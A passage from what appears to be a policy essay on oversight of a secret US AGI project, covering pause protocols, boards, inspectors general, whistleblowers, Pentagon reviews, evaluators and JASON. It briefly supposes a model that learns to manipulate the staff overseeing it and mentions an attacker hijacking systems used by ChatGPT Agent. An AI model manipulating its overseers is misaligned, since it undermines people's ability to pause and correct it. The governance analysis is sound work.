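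So on the public evidence, neither Genesis nor the force is a centralised AGI project. That evidence is limited, because a government might not announce a secret project. Officials are also preparing facilities that such a project could use. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for a plan to expand computing for AI, including high-security sites and a test range.

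Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, advise against a national project altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high whether companies or the government build it. Compared with light regulation of private companies, they expect a national project to lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have the models, but to raise the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are opinions. Still, good oversight inside a project would not stop a rival state from feeling threatened by it.

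### Seven safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safety measures for such a project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many people she interviewed, who they were or where they disagreed, so her proposals are better read as informed advice than as a survey of expert opinion.

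The last column of the table compares her proposals with earlier cases. Most of the comparisons are not hers.

| Safety feature | What it requires | Loss of influence it might repair |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports to the leadership, a channel for dissent and protection for whistleblowers | Officials stopped Szilard's petition before it reached Truman |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and restarting it takes evidence of safety | Sakharov could only ask Khrushchev to cancel a test |
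| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal powers approve training and internal use | The scientific panel of 1945 could only advise |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | The bomb's designers judged for themselves whether it might ignite the atmosphere |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the developers track rivals and plan for crises | Ellsberg could not test the forecasts of a missile gap |
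| Verification project | Researchers outside the secret core develop ways to check compliance with treaties | Franck's committee wanted international control but had no part in working out how to enforce it |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may decide and how much they may speed up research | AI researchers could replace the designers' expertise |

Under the first feature, technical teams would report on a schedule, and also whenever computing increased by a set amount or a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

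Less urgent disagreements would go to a panel, an option Szilard did not have for his petition in 1945. She models the panel on one used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations. A Commission employee who disputes a safety decision can take the case to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal against its decision. She would also let the employee stay anonymous by sending a representative.

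The pause rules go further than anything the nuclear scientists had. A worried engineer would contact one designated person, who would have to stop the training run. That person would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Managers would need a written justification within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

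Letting many people stop a run invites false alarms and sabotage, so the time limit on each pause matters. Suppose 500 people can stop a run and each does so by mistake once in ten years. The project would have 50 false alarms a year. If managers resolved each one within an hour, the project would lose about 50 hours, or 0.6 percent of the year. If each took a week, the project would be stopped for most of the year. These figures are illustrative, and a saboteur would not act at random, but they suggest that a project could let junior staff order short pauses without losing much time.

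The board is the most important feature because it would have the final say on safety. Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. The most important decisions would need a supermajority. Developers would have to present a safety case before each stage. The board would stay out of strategy as far as possible, so elected leaders would still decide what the AI was for and how to use it.

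Hastings-Woodhouse compares the AGI board with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The President appoints up to five experts, with the Senate's approval and no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must let them in and respond to their recommendations, but it doesn't have to accept them. She wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding. Choosing its members would be hard, because experts disagree far more about the dangers of AI than about the safety of nuclear plants.

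She would keep the team that estimates risk separate from the people who manage it, including the board and the safety teams, because their judgements about which risks are worth taking could distort the estimates. She would also keep the analysts who follow China away from the developers, since exaggerated reports of a rival's progress can justify going faster. The verification researchers could work at an Energy Department laboratory with lower clearances, which would make it easier to recruit them and to cooperate with other countries.

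Automated research has no close parallel in the nuclear cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, founders keep real authority partly because the funder has nobody else to ask. If AI systems can do the research, the funder may need far fewer founders, and those who remain will struggle to follow the work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI made development 30 times faster, humans might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. She wants a hard limit on the acceleration.

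She also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. It would be difficult to persuade a government to accept that pause if it had started the project to win a race. In 1945 James Byrnes thought Congress would expect a result for its two billion dollars, and an AGI project would cost much more.

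### Congress

During the Second World War almost nobody in Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for. Officials paid for it out of broad military accounts until early 1944, when they needed more money than they could easily take that way. They told three House leaders about the project in February and four senators in June, and those seven helped get the money approved without debate. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, had asked about one of the project's plants in 1943. He dropped the matter when Secretary of War Stimson asked him to, and got a full account only after he became President.

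US law now requires the Pentagon to report to its oversight committees in Congress every year on its secret "special access" programmes, and normally to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The Secretary of Defense can leave the most sensitive details out of these reports and give them only to the senior member from each party on each committee. A secret AI project could therefore meet these requirements even if only a dozen or so legislators knew the details.

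Those legislators could do more than any other reviewer, because Congress can cut off a programme's money, demand documents and change the law. But members can do little publicly with the secret information they receive. Senator Ron Wyden sat on the intelligence committee while the government was secretly collecting Americans' phone records. In 2011 he warned that people would be angry when they learned how officials were interpreting the law, but he couldn't disclose the interpretation. The collection continued until after Snowden's leaks in 2013.

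The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. A member who disclosed secrets about a current AI programme in the same way could still lose a committee seat and further access to classified information, and might help a foreign enemy.

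Expertise is also scarce. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and legislators often can't bring their own staff to the most secret briefings. They would have to rely on the programme's managers to explain whether a model was safe. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will probably investigate AI companies. New committee chairs could start inquiries their predecessors didn't want, but they would need the same technical help.

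### Inspectors general

Federal departments have internal investigators, called inspectors general, who look into waste, lawbreaking and danger. A 1978 law lets them read agency records, subpoena documents and receive complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general sends Congress a report twice a year, and the department must release it within 60 days, with secrets removed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that these offices have enough AI expertise to test a project's safety work. She suggests a special inspector general for AGI, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

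The Defense Secretary can bar the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain matters, including operational plans and intelligence, if he considers it necessary for national security. He must give Congress his reasons, which makes a ban politically awkward, but the committees that receive them already have trouble discussing secrets in public.

An inspector general can criticise even the Secretary. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Pete Hegseth had sent sensitive details of an attack in Yemen through Signal, a commercial messaging app, and that this could have endangered American pilots. Hegseth declined an interview. The department could supply only some of the messages, so the investigators used the copies published by *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. Investigators examining a classified AI model are unlikely to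 have a journalist's copy of its logs if the department's records are incomplete.

The President can also remove an inspector general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector general who wanted to criticise an AI project the president favoured would have to consider the risk of being dismissed.

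### Whistleblowers

An engineer who finds a danger in a classified programme can report it to an inspector general and, in many cases, to a congressional committee whose members have the right access, but can't lawfully take it to a newspaper. For the intelligence agencies, a 1998 law gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint seems credible, and then gives the head of the agency seven days to pass it to Congress.

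In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not pass it on to Congress within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers had advised him that the law did not require it. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees and the press demanded the complaint, and Congress received it some weeks later. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

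The channel eventually worked, but it needed an inspector willing to risk his job. Similar complaints about secret AI work in the intelligence agencies could now go through Jay Clayton, who also leads the force meant to keep America ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He wouldn't necessarily block a complaint, but one asking for a pause would conflict with his other job.

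Most of the people who understand an AI model work for a contractor. Federal law protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove for AI, because nobody can be specific about a disaster that experts are unsure will happen. She favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would also protect more people whose warnings are mistaken, but a mistaken warning does much less harm if it goes to a cleared inspector rather than the public.

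Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or dangers, whether to the government or inside their company. But it uses nearly the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger". If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would help most at commercial laboratories, because an engineer with a security clearance would still need to find someone cleared to hear the report.

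Even a protected whistleblower can lose access to secret work. A 2012 presidential directive forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint. The employee can eventually ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend that the agency restore the clearance. Oppenheimer had less protection than this in 1954, but it may still not be enough for someone whose career depends on a clearance.

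### Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's own reviews

OpenAI's contract cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (number 3000.09, first issued in 2012), with its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and the department must obtain approval again before fielding them. At each stage the reviewers consider matters such as testing, legality and how people can stop the system if it fails.

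Some weapons skip this review, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary can also waive most of the review when the military need is urgent. The review can catch a badly tested weapon, but it is not independent of the people who want to build it. All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, and one of those who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael.

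The 2023 text may no longer be in force. Edwards reports that the June 2026 memorandum ordered the Defense Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update was therefore due in early September. A yearly review makes sense for such a fast-moving technology, but it means the directive gives little protection to a laboratory that relies on it in a long contract, unless the contract fixes the version, as OpenAI says its own does.

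The Pentagon can also change related rules without telling the public. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine for choosing targets, which is unclassified but not publicly available. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and gives more attention to protecting civilians. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

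The doctrine describes possible future developments and does not approve a particular weapon. Still, a laboratory that agreed to "appropriate" human oversight would want to know that the customer's idea of "appropriate" was changing. The most recent public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

### Government evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It works through voluntary agreements with laboratories and can't stop a release. The June 2026 executive order also kept government scrutiny of new models voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

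Voluntary testing can find real faults. In 2025 CAISI found a way for an attacker to take control of computer systems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Both sides wanted the fault fixed quickly. It is less clear what would happen if a fault took six months to repair, or if the Pentagon was the customer waiting for the model.

CAISI has one advantage over a private evaluator because it is part of the government. It leads a task force on testing AI for national security, whose members include the Defense and Energy Departments and the NSA. Officials could give its staff clearances and let them examine a classified deployment. But CAISI is in the Commerce Department, which has no general authority over how the Pentagon uses a model, so its evaluators would need the Pentagon's permission.

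Britain's AI Security Institute has many technical staff and tests models from the leading American laboratories before release, usually with the laboratory's agreement. It cannot inspect an American classified network unless the United States allows it. It would improve safety there mainly by finding flaws in the common version of a model before the government received its own version. Both the institute and its American counterpart could miss a flaw that appeared only after a model was specially trained for military work.

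### The JASON advisers

JASON, a group of scientists founded in 1960, may be the best precedent for independent technical advice on classified government work. Its members are mostly university professors, many with high clearances, who spend part of the summer studying problems for the Pentagon and other agencies. They choose new members themselves and return to their universities after the summer's work, so they depend on the government much less than full-time officials do.

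In 1967 four members of JASON wrote a secret study of whether the United States should use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They concluded that using them would gain little and might provoke attacks on American forces with similar weapons. Nobody can show that the study changed a decision, since few leaders seriously favoured using the weapons. JASON had a clearer effect in 1995, when it found that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable for the foreseeable future without nuclear explosions. A week later, President Clinton relied partly on this finding when he backed a complete ban on nuclear tests.

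The independence of JASON's members gave the government a second opinion, but not necessarily a more peaceful one. They sometimes promoted weapons themselves. For example, they proposed the electronic barrier of sensors and mines that the United States built to slow the movement of troops and supplies into South Vietnam.

Prestige did not guarantee good foresight about AI either. In a 2017 report to the Pentagon, JASON saw great progress in AI but no sign of a similar revolution in AGI, a common opinion among computer scientists at the time. A cleared panel of eminent physicists could make the same mistake, so a panel on secret AI should include people who have recently built or attacked such systems.

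JASON's access has always depended on finding a sponsor. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency asked it to admit three members the agency had chosen. JASON refused, and the agency ended its support. Another Pentagon office took over. The Pentagon ended that arrangement in 2019, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency became its sponsor. The group survived both times because it had more than one customer. A panel created for a single secret AI project would have no other sponsor to turn to.

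### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, two AI companies made promises that raised hopes of better outside review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having evaluators from other organisations work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, when developers still have time to change it. They might also examine a government version before delivery. After delivery, evaluators embedded at Anthropic would be shut out of the Pentagon's networks, as Anthropic is. OpenAI's cleared staff may see more, but an evaluator would need a clearance and the government's agreement to join them.

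The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Each company promised four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
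- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four promises mentions classified work. "Deployment" could include a military network, but a company can monitor such a network only as far as the customer allows. Amazon and Microsoft, which run cloud services for classified government work, are not signatories.

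The accord also leaves the auditor's independence uncertain. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to lead a working group on it, according to Stan. They could ask the Pentagon to let cleared auditors examine models on its networks, which would be a small but important change to a one-page document.

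The Justice Department's new AI task force, announced on 5 November, is unlikely to fill this gap because secret government use of AI is not among its listed tasks. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, those tasks are to coordinate investigations and lawsuits and to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies.

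### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Almost all of these reviewers need a clearance, an invitation, documents or money from the people they are reviewing. They may also go easy on a programme to be invited back. This can greatly affect the evidence. Suppose 1,000 records from a model include ten that show a dangerous failure. A reviewer who picks 100 at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If the programme's managers pick the 100, the chance depends on what they want the reviewer to see, and may be zero. OpenAI had invited the July 2026 investigators, but they still had to go back to the company twice for better data.

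A law can give reviewers access that the programme can't refuse. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed what the nuclear facilities board could see and whom it could talk to. The board objected, and the following year Congress strengthened the board's right to information and access. An AI board would need similar rights to enter the building, choose which records to read and question staff without their managers present. It should also be able to get clearances for its experts from an agency that doesn't run the project.

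Fixed terms make it harder to dismiss a critic, though less than they once did. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret surveillance programmes, serve six-year terms. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. The Supreme Court has widened the President's power to remove such officials in recent years. Congress could partly compensate by letting a board keep working with empty seats, or by placing some reviewers in an office that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office.

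JASON's history shows the value of a separate budget. If the AGI project paid its reviewers, its director could threaten their funding without criticising their work. Congress could instead give the reviewers their own budget line for several years at a time. It already requires the President's budget to show both what inspectors general requested and what he proposes to give them, so legislators can see any proposed cut.

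Reviewers also need a response to their findings. Glenn Fowler warned about unsafe bombs in 1974, and the government took sixteen years to act fully, partly because nobody had to accept or reject his warning by a deadline. The nuclear facilities board can require the Energy Secretary to respond to its recommendations. A similar rule for AI could require the project's director to accept a safety finding or reject it in a signed statement with reasons, and to send the finding and the response to the committees in Congress. The director could still reject good advice.

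A reviewer who hears only from the programme may come to think as its managers do. The secret court that approves intelligence surveillance used to hear only from the government. A 2015 law gave it a panel of cleared outsiders who can argue the other side in important cases, but the judges mostly decide when to call them, which limits their role. The Drell panel, also made up of cleared outsiders, gave Congress an outside view in 1990.

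Timed declassification lets outsiders check the reviewers later. Under Obama's order, most historically valuable secret records become public after 25 years, unless an exemption applies. That is far too late for AI, since a model may be obsolete within two years. The 2015 law on the surveillance court is more useful here, because it requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable. Congress could require the same for AI safety findings within a year, with the military details removed. Officials who wanted a longer delay could ask the board for it and explain why.
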